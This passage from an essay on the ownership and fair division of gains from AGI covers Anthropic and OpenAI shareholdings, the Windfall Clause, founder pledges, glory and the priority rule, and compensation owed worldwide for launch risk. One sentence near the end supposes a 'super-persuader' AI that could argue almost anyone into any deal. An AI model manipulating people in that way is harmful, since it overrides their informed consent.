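Anthropic had to disclose its main owners when it listed on the stock market. Amazon now owns 14.7% and Google 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Neither stake carries votes. The seven co-founders together own about 10%, worth nearly $150 billion at the initial price of $83 a share. Each planned to sell about 3.4 million shares in the listing, for about $280 million at that price, and keep around 240 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Gulf News reports that the listing made thousands of employees millionaires.

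If Anthropic one day earned $1.2 trillion in a year and paid it all to shareholders, each founder would receive about $17 billion before tax, Amazon about $176 billion and Google about $164 billion. The retired bus driver from the first section would get a very small part of Amazon's payment if her pension fund held Amazon shares.

*Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company set aside up to 20% of the shares on offer for ordinary investors. It offered only 980 million shares, so this allocation was at most about 1% of the company. Foreigners also own part of it. The Taiwanese chip maker TSMC was one of seven technology companies that bought $26 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the listing. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC has invested more than $4.5 billion, and the investment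 firms ICONIQ and Menlo Ventures hold stakes worth about $17 billion and $14 billion. Those three figures come from press reports rather than the prospectus, which does not name smaller shareholders individually.

Control of Anthropic is separate from the right to its profits. Founder LLC holds one share with 50.1% of the votes, and a trust holds another that lets it appoint most of the board, but neither share pays its holder anything.

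OpenAI is still private, so its ownership is harder to establish. When it reorganised in October 2025, it said that its non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26%, Microsoft about 27%, and staff, former staff and other investors the remaining 47%. The foundation's stake was then worth about $130 billion, according to Next Wave Wire's *OpenAI’s $250 Million Jobs Push Arrives* (2026). In February 2026 OpenAI said it had secured another $110 billion from investors, in a deal that valued the company at $730 billion before the new money. The new shares would therefore make up about 13% of the company, and if the foundation bought none of them, its stake would fall to about 23%.

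Nobody can yet check that estimate against a public prospectus. In May, Reuters cited an unnamed source who said OpenAI might list as early as September. By October, the company was planning to list in 2027, according to *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026).

### How the Windfall Clause would work

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI companies promise to give away part of any windfall before one has a clear prospect of earning it. The promise costs little at that stage because every company thinks a windfall unlikely. A company would sign a contract with a distributor, an organisation that receives the money and spends it for the public good. The contract would also cover the company's subsidiaries. From then on, the company would owe a share of its profits that rises in brackets, like an income tax.

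The report offers a set of brackets as an illustration rather than a firm proposal. This is how they would apply to a company that earned $3 trillion in a year, or 2.5% of today's world output:

| Profits as a share of world output | The same bracket in dollars today | Share the company gives | What it owes on $3 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | First $120 billion | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | Next $1.08 trillion | 1% | $10.8 billion |
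| 1% to 10% | Next $10.8 trillion | 20% | $360 billion |
| Above 10% | Everything else | 50% | $0 |

The company would give away $370.8 billion, or about 12% of its profits, and keep more than $2.6 trillion. Split equally, the gift would be about $45 for each person on Earth, or about $370 each if it went only to the poorest billion. For some of them, $370 could be a large part of a year's income.

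Each rate applies only to the profits within its bracket, so a company always gains by earning more. The 1% bracket is partly for practice, since small early payments would show that the company accepts the contract and would test the distributor before much money was at stake. The lower brackets are also lenient, so a company with profits of $1.2 trillion would owe less than 1% of them.

The report favors worldwide distribution by default, because AI's effects will be worldwide, but it doesn't settle whether each country should get the same amount, each person should, or the poor should come first. It says the spending should be effective and accountable, have public legitimacy, and be acceptable to the companies. The last requirement could easily conflict with the others, since a company will more readily sign if it can influence where the money goes.

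A company might sign a promise to share windfall profits to win over customers and recruits, or to make governments less likely to seize its assets. The last motive has a precedent in Union Minière, a Belgian mining company in the Congo that made embarrassingly large profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

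### Whether company law allows it

Company directors in the United States have to act in the company's interests, so shareholders might object to a promise to give away hundreds of billions. In their report, O'Keefe and colleagues base their answer mainly on the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Delaware courts give directors wide discretion and have accepted that charity can benefit a company, provided that the gift is reasonable. To judge what is reasonable, the courts have looked at the federal limit on tax deductions for corporate gifts, which was 10% of yearly taxable income when the report appeared. In a talk, O'Keefe counted seven cases in which shareholders had challenged a company's giving, and the company had won all seven.

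A payment under the clause could exceed 10% of a year's income, as it does in the $3 trillion example. "The Windfall Clause" argues that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost when the company made it. It compares the promise with the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors had recently valued the company at $100 million. The options later brought him more than $5.3 billion, but that did not make them excessive when Facebook granted them.

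"The Windfall Clause" estimates the expected cost of such a promise for a hypothetical company that in 2019 had a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year forever, starting in 2060. With future payments discounted at 10% a year, the estimate is $649 million. This comes from multiplying by 0.9 for each year of delay, whereas the usual method of dividing by 1.1 gives about $1.1 billion. Either figure is small for a giant company but more than the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave, which was $414 million in 2010 dollars.

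The calculation is different for a leading developer in late 2026. Suppose it has a 10% chance of earning $3 trillion a year from 2036 onwards. That prospect would be worth about $1.3 trillion today, close to the value investors have put on Anthropic, and the expected cost of the clause would be about $157 billion. A board could hardly call that small, so the argument from low expected cost becomes much weaker. But Anthropic and OpenAI are now public benefit corporations, which must pursue a social good as well as profit, so their directors should find a large gift easier to defend.

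O'Keefe and colleagues expected companies to become less willing to sign the Windfall Clause, a pledge to share windfall profits, as such profits came closer, so they called the project time-sensitive. No leading developer appears to have signed it.

### Ways out of the promise

A company could try to move its profits beyond the clause's reach. Profits shifted to a subsidiary would still count, because the contract covers the whole group. The company could not lawfully pay them out as dividends first, since dividends may come only from what remains after its debts. Selling the AI system to a company that had not signed would not help either, the authors argue, because the seller would want a price that reflected all the future profits, and that price would itself count as profit.

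That last reply assumes that the seller wants a high price. If the same people owned both companies, they could sell the system cheaply and collect the windfall through the buyer. A court might treat this as fraud, but someone would have to prove that the price was too low, and nobody has ever had to value an AGI. The clause also binds companies rather than people. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a competitor, and engineers who knew how to build AGI could do the same to escape a promise they disliked.

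A company might also avoid showing a profit by spending everything it earns on training the next model. It may then report a loss while becoming more powerful every year. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest basing payments on the company's market value instead, which managers can't easily push down without angering shareholders. The company might then owe money in a year when it made no profit. Alternatively, it could give the distributor shares, which would rise in value with the company even if it paid no dividends.

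The company could also refuse to pay. With profits of 1% of world output, it would be among the most powerful organisations in the world, and could hire the best lawyers or bribe and threaten officials. The authors suggest that the contract should name a country with strong courts, make the company pay the distributor's legal costs, and give the distributor access to any AI that would help the company in court. These measures seem useful if the company wants to win a lawsuit, but they would do much less if it no longer fears the police, and the authors concede that their clause cannot solve this problem.

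Another objection is that private donors should not decide how to spend such sums. Elected governments could tax the windfall instead, and O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, a shorter paper on the same proposal, accept that taxation might be better overall. But they argue that the clause requires only individual companies to agree, not political majorities, and that it could pay people abroad, whereas governments spend taxes mostly on their own residents. To reduce private control over who receives the money, the longer report suggests electing some of the distributor's managers, giving international organisations a role, or letting individuals challenge the distributor's decisions in court. None of these measures would give the public any say over the AI itself, which the company would still control.

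### OpenAI's profit cap and the foundation

OpenAI once made a promise much like the Windfall Clause. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in, with everything above the cap going to the non-profit. Someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion.

The reorganisation of 2025 replaced the cap with ordinary shares and gave the non-profit a large block of them. Taylor (2025) announced beforehand, in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*, that the stake would exceed $100 billion and make the non-profit one of the best-resourced philanthropic organisations in the world. Whether the exchange was good for the public depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. Suppose the caps would have allowed investors $1 trillion in total, and the non-profit holds a quarter of the shares. If OpenAI paid out $1 trillion over its lifetime, the non-profit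 would receive $250 billion from its shares, but would have received nothing under the cap. If OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, the non-profit would receive $1.25 trillion from its shares, but would have received $4 trillion under the cap. The non-profit would receive the same amount either way if OpenAI paid out about $1.33 trillion.

So the foundation is better off than under the cap if OpenAI does moderately well, but worse off if OpenAI makes the very large profits the cap was meant for. OpenAI also announced that the foundation would receive more shares if the share price rose more than tenfold after 15 years, which could make up part of the difference.

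The foundation legally owns its shares, so its claim is firmer than a pledge. But the cap was also a legal arrangement, and it ended after about six years, before any windfall had tested it. The foundation may spend money anywhere, and OpenAI describes its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, but people outside the United States have no guaranteed share. The foundation's spending so far is small relative to its wealth. A commitment of $1 billion in 2026 was less than 1% of its stake's value the year before.

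### OpenAI's offer of shares to the government

OpenAI's proposal that leading developers give 5% of their shares to the US government would benefit only Americans. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, its own 5% would be worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 per American. Ekonomist's *Sam Altman’ın Washington hamlesi* reports that the company would donate the shares and wants Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI to join. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* gives a range of 1% to 5% and says that talks with the White House have gone on for more than a year.

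The Financial Times reported the 5% figure. President Trump has confirmed only the general idea that Americans could become partners in AI companies. The offer is not binding, and a formal plan would probably need Congress's approval, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Proposes 5% Equity Stake* (2026).

### The pledges at Anthropic

Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, which would be almost $120 billion at the initial share price. Such pledges usually aren't legally binding before the money is given. O'Keefe and colleagues mention a stricter model, the Founders Pledge, which binds entrepreneurs to give a percentage of the proceeds when they sell their shares.

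Some Anthropic shares have already gone to donor-advised funds, which are charity accounts whose donors recommend where the money goes but cannot take it back. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has the right to vote 4.6 million shares held by such funds. Even if all of them came from him, they are less than 2% of the shares he owns or votes. The founders had few opportunities to sell before the recent listing, so it would be unfair to read much into this yet, but they still hold most of the money they promised to give away.

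In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the initial price, into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if shareholders agreed. With the pledges of founders and staff, this would bring the shares intended for the public good to roughly 20% of the total. The fund and the founders' pledge of 80% of their holdings account for about 13 percentage points of this. The remaining 7 or so would have to come mostly from staff. About half of them take part in a scheme in which the company matches the shares they pledge, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Commits 5% Of Its Stock To A New 'Public Benefit' Fund*.

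The fund could grow in a windfall. dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Commits 5% Stake To New Public Benefit Fund* (2026) reports that the board may, but does not have to, add another 2% of the shares for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. The fund's potential size depends heavily on how those rises are counted. If the company's value reached ten times the baseline and each step had to be 50% above the last, there would be five full steps, and the fund could reach 15% of the shares. If each step were half of the original baseline, there would be eighteen, and it could reach 41%.

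The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so the shares stay under the company's control until the fund gives them away. Unlike a private foundation, it does not have to pay out 5% of its assets each year, and it can disclose less. It can also do things a charity cannot, such as paying individuals directly. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor quoted by Pollard and Grantham-Philips, regards the announcement as a statement of what the company intends to do, not something it has done.

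Anthropic has said that the fund might make payments to "specific populations", without saying which. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told the Associated Press in May that she expected the company's success to help people around the world share in the prosperity from AI. The fund's structure would allow payments to the nurse in Peru, but she has no claim to any, and Anthropic has yet to explain who will choose the recipients.

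## Glory, and what the participants in a launch deserve

Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away most of their wealth, but it is hard to see how they could give away the credit for building the company's AI. If one of them launched AGI and later died penniless, people would still remember who launched it. This lasting recognition, or glory, is therefore a separate reward from the money.

Glory is also separate from power and from private satisfaction in the work. If a secret government project launched AGI and never revealed who worked on it, the staff would have their salaries, the officials in charge would have power over the system, and the engineers would know that they had solved a very hard problem, but none of them would have any glory. Alan Turing, who died in 1954, has a great deal of glory and no money or power.

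Hobbes used the word differently in *De Cive*, where he said that people seek each other's company either for gain or for glory. By glory he meant a good opinion of oneself, which someone can have without being famous. But he believed that this feeling comes from comparing oneself favourably with others, so it can cause much the same rivalry as fame does.

### Being praised and deserving praise

Smith argues in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* that people want praise but also want to be praiseworthy, to deserve praise whether or not anyone gives it. Someone who enjoys applause for something he did not do is enjoying another person's applause, which Smith calls vanity. He sees nothing wrong with wanting praise one has earned, though he thinks a wise man can do without it.

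At an AI developer, the two wishes could lead to different decisions. Suppose a safety team finds a flaw a week before the launch and persuades the company to wait two months to fix it. If the flaw would have killed everyone, securing that delay is one of the most praiseworthy things anybody has ever done. But nobody may ever be sure of that, and if a competitor launches in the meantime, people may remember the team only for coming second. A person who mainly wants praise therefore has a reason to keep quiet about the flaw.

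### How glory differs from money

Glory is a positional good. Hobbes wrote that if all men have it, "no man hath it". Brennan and Pettit (2000) argue in *The Hidden Economy of Esteem* that even ordinary esteem is partly comparative. We compare people when we admire them for being honest or considerate, as well as when we admire them for coming top in an exam. Someone who picks up the litter outside her garden wins more admiration if nobody else on the street does it than if everybody does. The same probably applies to caution with AI. The first developer to hold back a finished system for an outside safety review might win a lot of admiration, and the tenth would win very little.

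No government can tax glory, and nobody can transfer it by contract, because people can't decide to be impressed, even if they can decide to applaud. Brennan and Pettit call esteem an "untradable commodity" in *The Economy of Esteem*. A founder might happily give away every share she owns but not the credit. A government could take 80% of her shares and give the proceeds to the nurse in Peru, but it could not redistribute people's admiration for her. The founder couldn't transfer that admiration either. If she signed a contract naming a colleague as the real inventor, people who believed it would admire him by mistake, and people who knew the truth would still admire her, perhaps even more for her generosity.

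Some of the benefits of glory can be transferred or taxed. A company's reputation can pass to a buyer along with its name, because customers often don't know who owns the company. Famous people can turn their fame into speaking fees, investment or votes, and a government can tax the fees. But the recognition itself stays with them, so even a tax that took all the profits from a launch would leave people with a reason to want to be first.

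Glory can also outlast the person who earned it. An 80-year-old researcher who dies a year before the launch she made possible will never spend any of the profits, but she may be famous for centuries. Hobbes thought that fame after death benefits people while they are alive, because they enjoy imagining it. Smith observed that men have thrown away their lives for a renown they knew they would not live to enjoy.

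A launch that kills everyone leaves nobody to admire the people who brought it about, so a person who wants glory has a reason to want the launch to be safe. But this is only limited reassurance, because the glory-seeker also gets nothing if a rival launches safely first. Someone who cared only about glory would be indifferent between a rival's safe launch and the end of the world.

### Glory as a cause of quarrels

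Hobbes argues in *Leviathan* that people quarrel for gain, safety and reputation. Two AI developers could have all three reasons. Each wants the other's customers, fears what the other would do with AGI, and wants to be the one history remembers. They could agree to divide up the customers and inspect each other's systems, but no agreement could make both of them the first to reach AGI.

*The Natural Laws of Good Manners* (2018), an article on Hobbes, distinguishes two ways he thinks glory leads to conflict: people compete for recognition, and they react violently to insults, even trifles such as "a word, a smile, a different opinion". Competition for recognition may explain why a developer wants to launch before its competitors do. Two chief executives may also stop speaking to each other because of an insult, which could matter just as much if they later need to agree on a delay.

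Hobbes also describes vainglorious men, whose high opinion of themselves rests on flattery or a past success. They rush into things but retreat when they see danger, because they would rather risk their honour, which an excuse can repair, than their lives. That may work in a battle, but a developer that rushes into a launch may be unable to retreat.

### The priority rule

Smith thought that mathematicians were unusually free from this kind of rivalry, because they can prove their results and so don't need the public's approval. He supposed that Isaac Newton never lost a quarter of an hour's peace over the public's neglect of his greatest book. But Newton fought for years with Gottfried Leibniz over who had invented calculus first, a question that a mathematical proof can't settle.

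Scientists give nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever discloses it first. This practice is now called the priority rule. The sociologist Robert Merton described it in 1957, according to a policy brief from SIEPR, an economics institute at Stanford. The runner-up gets little or nothing, even if she worked independently and was only a day late. One reason for such a harsh rule, the economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David pointed out, is that a second discovery of the same thing adds nothing to what people know. The rule also encourages scientists to publish quickly, because a secret discovery earns them no credit.

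The philosopher Michael Strevens defends the rule in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) as a way of allocating effort among research programmes for the benefit of society. A simplified example shows how this could work. Ten teams are trying to make the same discovery, and only one of two possible methods will work. Everyone thinks method A has a 60% chance of working and method B a 40% chance. If all ten teams choose A, each has a 6% chance of making the discovery first. A team that switched to B would have a 40% chance. Teams will therefore keep switching until six are using A and four are using B, when each has a 10% chance. Society then gets the discovery whichever method works.

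The rule would probably do less good in a race to AGI. The leading developers already use broadly similar methods, and a failed experiment usually harms only the team that tried it, whereas a failed launch could kill everyone. The rule also gives people little reason to check each other's work. Felipe Romero makes this objection to Strevens's defence in *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017), arguing that the rule systematically discourages scientists from repeating experiments to check the results. An engineer who spent a year confirming that another developer's system was safe would be doing very useful work but would be unlikely to become famous for it.

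Settling who was first might also take a long time. *Priority of discovery in the life sciences* distinguishes disclosing a discovery, which happens on a definite date, from validating it, which can take much longer, especially if the discovery is very original. Others might argue for years after a developer announced AGI about whether the system was AGI.

### Haste and reliability

*Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help* (Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan, 2021) presents an evolutionary computer model of scientists competing for credit, in which successful habits become more common over time. When the model rewards being first, the population shifts towards studies with smaller samples, which are less reliable and less informative.

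A simpler case with two labs shows why. Each lab has to work out which side of a biased coin comes up 60% of the time, and each toss takes a day. A lab that picks the side it has seen more often will be right about 85% of the time after 25 tosses, but only 68% of the time after 5. Only the first lab to publish can get the credit, and only if its answer is right. If both labs toss the coin 25 times and are equally likely to publish first, each has about a 42% chance of getting the credit. If one lab instead stops after 5 tosses, it is certain to publish first, so its chance rises to 68%. But if both stop after 5 tosses, each has only a 34% chance, and the first published answer is wrong almost a third of the time.

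Some journals now offer "scoop protection", which lets scientists publish a result even if a competitor has just published it. If the slower lab in the example received 80% as much credit for a right answer as the faster one, a lab with a careful competitor could expect about 76% of full credit by tossing the coin 25 times, and 68% by stopping after 5. A lab with a hasty competitor would also do better by being patient. In Tiokhin and colleagues' model, scoop protection also reduces the harm, as do higher start-up costs for each study. But in Biocompare's *Scoop Protection Helps Ensure Reliability of Science*, Tiokhin warns that scoop protection is "no panacea".

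These results come from simulated scientists, and a launch that goes wrong, unlike a study, may be impossible to repeat. Still, the reason for haste seems to apply to launches too. Scoop protection for AGI would mean honouring a careful developer that came second almost as much as the one that came first. A prize committee could announce such a policy, but the public might not feel the same way.

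### What AI developers have said about their motives

People who want glory have a reason to hide it because, as the philosopher Jon Elster put it, "nothing is so unimpressive as behaviour designed to impress". Brennan and Pettit, who quote this remark, think the problem is smaller than it seems, partly because people rarely act only to impress. Still, it makes public statements poor evidence of whether someone wants glory. Private papers are better evidence, and some became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in California in April 2026.

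The most revealing remarks come from the journal of Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI and its president. In 2017 he wrote about getting the company away from Musk, asking, "Is he the 'glorious leader' that I would pick?" and "Financially, what would take me to $1B?" Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI has acknowledged the journal is real. According to *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'* (Atkins, 2026), Brockman wrote the question about money days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a non-profit. Feedbagel's *OpenAI president Greg Brockman testifies in Musk lawsuit* reports that at the trial he called reading the entries aloud "very painful" but said he was not ashamed of any of them.

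Brockman was not writing for an audience, so the journal is good evidence that he thought about becoming very rich. It is much weaker evidence about glory, because the "glorious leader" is Musk, and wondering who should lead a company is different from wanting to be famous. A question in a journal also doesn't show how much the money mattered to him compared with his other goals.

The rivals' statements about each other are more dramatic and less reliable, because each side had a lawsuit to win. Sam Altman testified that the co-founders felt no single person should control AGI and that Musk was not a good fit for the company, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Musk alleges that Altman and Brockman enriched themselves by turning OpenAI into a business. OpenAI and Altman reply that Musk's real aim is to hold back a competitor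 of his own AI company, xAI, as Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports. Smith observed that people who dislike a man attribute his good deeds to vanity, while his friends attribute them to a love of what is honourable, and that the man himself may not know which motive he had.

Two days before the trial, Musk texted Brockman to ask about a settlement. When Brockman suggested that Musk drop his claims against the individuals, Musk replied that Brockman and Altman would soon be "the most hated men in America", according to The Next Web. Musk evidently expected them to care about their reputations. But people can want to avoid disgrace without wanting glory. Smith quotes Cicero's observation that many people who despise glory are still deeply hurt by unjust criticism.

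### The argument from desert

Whatever their motives, participants may deserve what they gain. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Participants make a decisive contribution to a successful launch.
2. They are responsible for that contribution.
3. People deserve rewards that match the benefits for which they are responsible.

If these are all true, and AGI does as much good as Bostrom hopes, then participants deserve enormous rewards.

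The participants' contribution may not have been decisive, because someone else would probably have launched soon afterwards. If a competitor would have launched 90 days later, the participants brought the launch forward by 90 days. That could still have saved many lives through earlier treatment, since about 15 million people die in 90 days at Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day. But the competitor might have used the time to make its system safer. With about 8.2 billion people alive, each percentage point of launch risk amounts to 82 million expected deaths. So if 90 more days of safety work would have reduced the risk by more than about 0.2 percentage points, launching first caused more expected deaths than it could have prevented.

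A defender of the participants could reply that people can deserve something without making a difference. A lifeguard who rescues a drowning child seems to deserve thanks even if another was about to dive in, but it would be odd to say that she also deserves a payment equal to the value of the child's life.

Participants also rely on the ideas of earlier researchers, many of whom worked at public expense, and on training text that millions of people wrote. This makes it hard to match rewards to contributions. If a launch is worth 100 and requires both the developer and everyone else, each side can say that its contribution made a difference of 100, but there is only 100 to share between them.

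Game theorists have a standard way to divide such a benefit, called the Shapley value. Each party's share is the amount it adds when it joins the others, averaged over every order in which the parties could join. With one developer and everyone else, each side gets 50. If a second developer could have done the job just as well, each developer gets about 17 and everyone else gets about 67. The method shows how quickly a developer's claim shrinks when someone else could have taken its place, but it is not really a theory of desert, since the developer that did not launch receives as much as the one that did.

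Luck complicates the premise about responsibility. A delayed delivery of chips or a power failure could decide which of two teams launches first. Smith devotes a section to how luck influences our judgments of merit, and he calls the effect an irregularity. Luck can't cancel desert altogether, because then nobody would deserve anything. A team that worked for ten years and won by a day deserves credit for ten years' work, but so does the team that lost by a day. Luck does undermine the case for treating them as differently as the priority rule does.

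The winners may also have been reckless. Suppose people believe beforehand that a developer is equally likely to be careful, with a launch risk of 1%, or reckless, with a launch risk of 20%. If the launch succeeds, they should still think there is about a 45% chance that it was reckless. People judge most dangerous activities partly by their accidents, but nobody would be left to judge a fatal launch. To know what the participants in a successful launch deserved, people would need to know how risky the developer had thought it was and whether anyone had ignored warnings. *Corporations in the Economy of Esteem* (2024), which Pettit co-wrote, suggests that companies could disclose their internal deliberations after a delay. That would help, provided the company could not choose which records survived.

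It is also doubtful that rewards should match benefits. Nordhaus estimates that innovators have kept only about 2% of the value they created, and few people think their customers cheated them of the rest. Perhaps people instead deserve rewards for effort or sacrifice. A safety researcher who gave up a fortune by resigning in protest would then deserve more than a colleague who stayed and became rich.

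### Credit and money

The argument from desert is stronger for credit than for money. Giving people credit for what they did is largely a matter of telling the truth, and Smith calls earned praise an act of justice. A historian can also credit the earlier researchers, the safety team and the competitor that was a day behind without taking anything material from the winners. She can also record that a reckless developer launched first without admiring that developer.

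People might not share out the credit so fairly. Rubin and Schneider (2020), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, reject the view that the priority rule fairly rewards scientists for the benefits they produce. They argue that the way news spreads through a scientific community can put some at a disadvantage. With AGI, the chief executive who announces the launch will probably get far more of the credit than engineers whose names the public never hears.

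Participants may deserve high pay, and perhaps a large bonus if their work was exceptional. But the roughly $17 billion each Anthropic founder could receive from one year of windfall profits is far more than they deserve, even before counting what participants might owe others for the risk they imposed. Unlike credit, the money could pay for other people's food and medicine. Most investors deserve it even less, since they did none of the work, although the early ones risked their savings.

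### Nozick's entitlement argument

Someone who wins a fair lottery does nothing to deserve the prize but is still entitled to it. The theory of justice in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) can explain why. It holds that people are entitled to what they have if they acquired it justly, or received it through a voluntary transfer from someone who was entitled to it. If an injustice occurred along the way, somebody must put it right.

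Nozick's best-known example is the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. A million fans each pay 25 cents extra to watch him play, and he ends up with $250,000, far more than anyone else. Nozick thinks if the fans were entitled to their money and chose to spend it this way, nobody else can complain. A developer could make the same argument about its customers. It would not have to show that its founders worked harder than their competitors, or that nobody else would have built AGI.

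The argument applies to shares and profits but not to glory. Chamberlain was entitled to his fans' quarters because they agreed to hand them over, but admiration cannot be transferred by agreement, so he could never be entitled to it in the same way.

The main objection concerns how people first come to own things. Nozick allows people to take unowned things provided that they leave no one worse off than if the things had remained free for everyone to use. He argues that a researcher who makes a new drug from common materials may charge whatever he likes, because other people are no worse off than they would be without the drug. The critics reply that this standard is too low. People might have done much better by owning the materials together and agreeing on terms for their use, and Nozick does not explain why the first person to take the materials should be able to prevent this. The same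 objection applies to a developer that trains AGI on humanity's writing. Even if nobody is worse off than before, the writers might reasonably have asked for a share of the profits.

The theory also protects present owners only if the history behind their ownership was just. Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, when it was a charity. "It's not OK to steal a charity," he said in court, according to Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026). If the non-profit received fair value for what it gave up, OpenAI's investors and staff can be entitled to their shares. If it didn't, somebody would have to work out who would otherwise have owned what, and how to treat people who later bought shares in good faith.

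## What is owed to people in other countries

A nurse in Peru owns no part of the developer and has no vote in the leading country. She might still have a claim to some of the gains from AGI, because the launch puts her life at risk, because people in her country supplied some of what went into the system, because justice requires rich countries to share with poor ones, or because helping her would cost little.

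In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, the philosophers Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that all people are entitled to benefit materially from technologies that transform the world, and that a mere opportunity to benefit is not enough. For example, an AI doctor is no use to the two billion people without an internet connection. They accept that inventors and investors may deserve more than others, and reject only the idea that inventors could be entitled to keep all the benefits. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would have to share the benefits.

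### Three principles for allocating the gains

Bostrom and colleagues propose three principles for allocating the gains from superintelligence. "Universal benefit" means that everyone who is alive at the transition or could be harmed by it gets some share in compensation for the risk. "Epsilon-magnanimity", named after the letter mathematicians use for a tiny quantity, means satisfying a wide range of wants when this takes only a minute fraction of all resources and there is little other objection. "Continuity" means keeping enough order for people to make deals while nobody knows who will win, and avoiding unnecessary concentration or reshuffling of wealth and power.

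The principles do not rest on a single moral theory. Bostrom and colleagues argue that the special circumstances of superintelligence are a reason to give sharing more weight, however much someone gives it today. Someone who cares nothing for fairness would have no fairness-based reason to accept universal benefit.

Continuity may do little for the nurse, because it would preserve much of the present distribution of wealth. A random reshuffle would, on average, improve her prospects at the expense of the rich. But Bostrom and colleagues observe that people who want to help the poor usually want less inequality, and few would be satisfied if some of the poor changed places with the rich.

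### The risk of a launch

A little girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI would still bear her share of the risk from a launch. Bostrom and colleagues use this example to argue that fairness requires her to receive a commensurate share of the benefits if things go well. The argument has three premises:

1. A launch exposes people everywhere to a risk of death.
2. Most of them have not agreed to it.
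3. Those who expose others to a serious risk for their own gain, without their consent, owe them compensation.

If these are true, the people behind a launch owe something to everyone alive. Poverty and nationality make no difference, so a banker in Zurich has the same claim as the girl.

The debt could be enormous. Suppose the launch risk is 1% and the developer owes each of the world's 8.2 billion people $10,000 for bearing it. The debt would then be $82 trillion, or about two-thirds of a year's world output. Nobody has established that $10,000 is the right figure, and it may be too low, since it implies that a life is worth $1 million. At $10 million per life, the debt would be $820 trillion. Under the illustrative brackets in the Windfall Clause, a company with profits of $3 trillion a year would need about 220 years to pay the $82 trillion.

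The third premise needs some qualification, because drivers put pedestrians at risk every day and aren't expected to compensate them for it. But most pedestrians also drive or ride in cars, so the risks and benefits roughly even out, and the risk from any one journey is tiny. The girl imposes no comparable risk on the developer, and a 1% chance of death is far greater than the risk from a car journey.

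A developer could also reply that the launch itself is the compensation. Someone with 40 years left to live loses 0.4 years on average from a 1% risk of immediate death. Five extra months of life from a successful launch would make up for that. At a risk of 20% she would need ten extra years, which is very little compared with the 1,400 that Bostrom thinks possible. This is a good reply if she gets the life-extending treatment, but if she can't afford it, she has borne the risk without compensation.

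Bostrom and colleagues caution in a footnote that making innovators pay for the risks they impose, without crediting them for the benefits they bring to others, could produce worse incentives than ignoring both. A fair calculation of what outsiders are owed should therefore subtract what they gain anyway from cheaper medicine and services.

Deciding when to pay is also hard. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) uses the rules for nuclear accidents, vaccine injuries and cross-border environmental damage as models for compensating people harmed by AI. A fund that pays victims afterwards could work if an AI system crashed a power grid, but a launch that killed everyone would leave nobody to make a claim. Bostrom and colleagues therefore suggest compensating people for the risk itself, especially when compensating them for the harm would be impossible.

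But the developer may not have the money to pay before the launch. If it paid only after a success, it would pay nothing if the launch killed everyone. If the debt rose with the risk, the developer would still have some reason to be careful, since it would owe twenty times as much at a 20% risk as at 1%. But somebody would have to estimate the risk, and with trillions of dollars at stake, the developer would have a strong incentive to dispute a high estimate.

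### Whether payment can replace consent

In his paper on timing, Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. But surgeons ask for permission before they operate. If a surgeon operated on a sleeping man without asking, cured him and left him $10,000, the man might be better off in every way, but the surgeon would still have wronged him.

Nobody could get permission from 8.2 billion people, and if everyone had to agree, one person's refusal could deny treatment to everyone else while 170,000 people died each day. A weaker standard would let governments agree on behalf of the people they represent. Countries already accept many shared risks this way, although a dictator's agreement is poor evidence of what his subjects want.

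Individual agreements can also be poor evidence. For someone living on $3 a day, $10,000 is about nine years' income, and she may accept the offer because she is desperate. Bostrom and colleagues also worry about a "super-persuader", an AI system that could argue almost anyone into almost any deal. Its owner could collect billions of signatures that proved nothing. They suggest that consent should perhaps count only if the person had her own qualified AI adviser or an AI guardian approved the deal for her.

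Payment seems only a partial substitute for consent. If a launch is a reasonable risk to take on everyone's behalf, sharing the gains makes it fairer to those who had no say. But a developer that launched at a 20% risk, when another month's work would have halved it, could not make up for that by promising everyone $200,000.

### Data, labour, minerals and research

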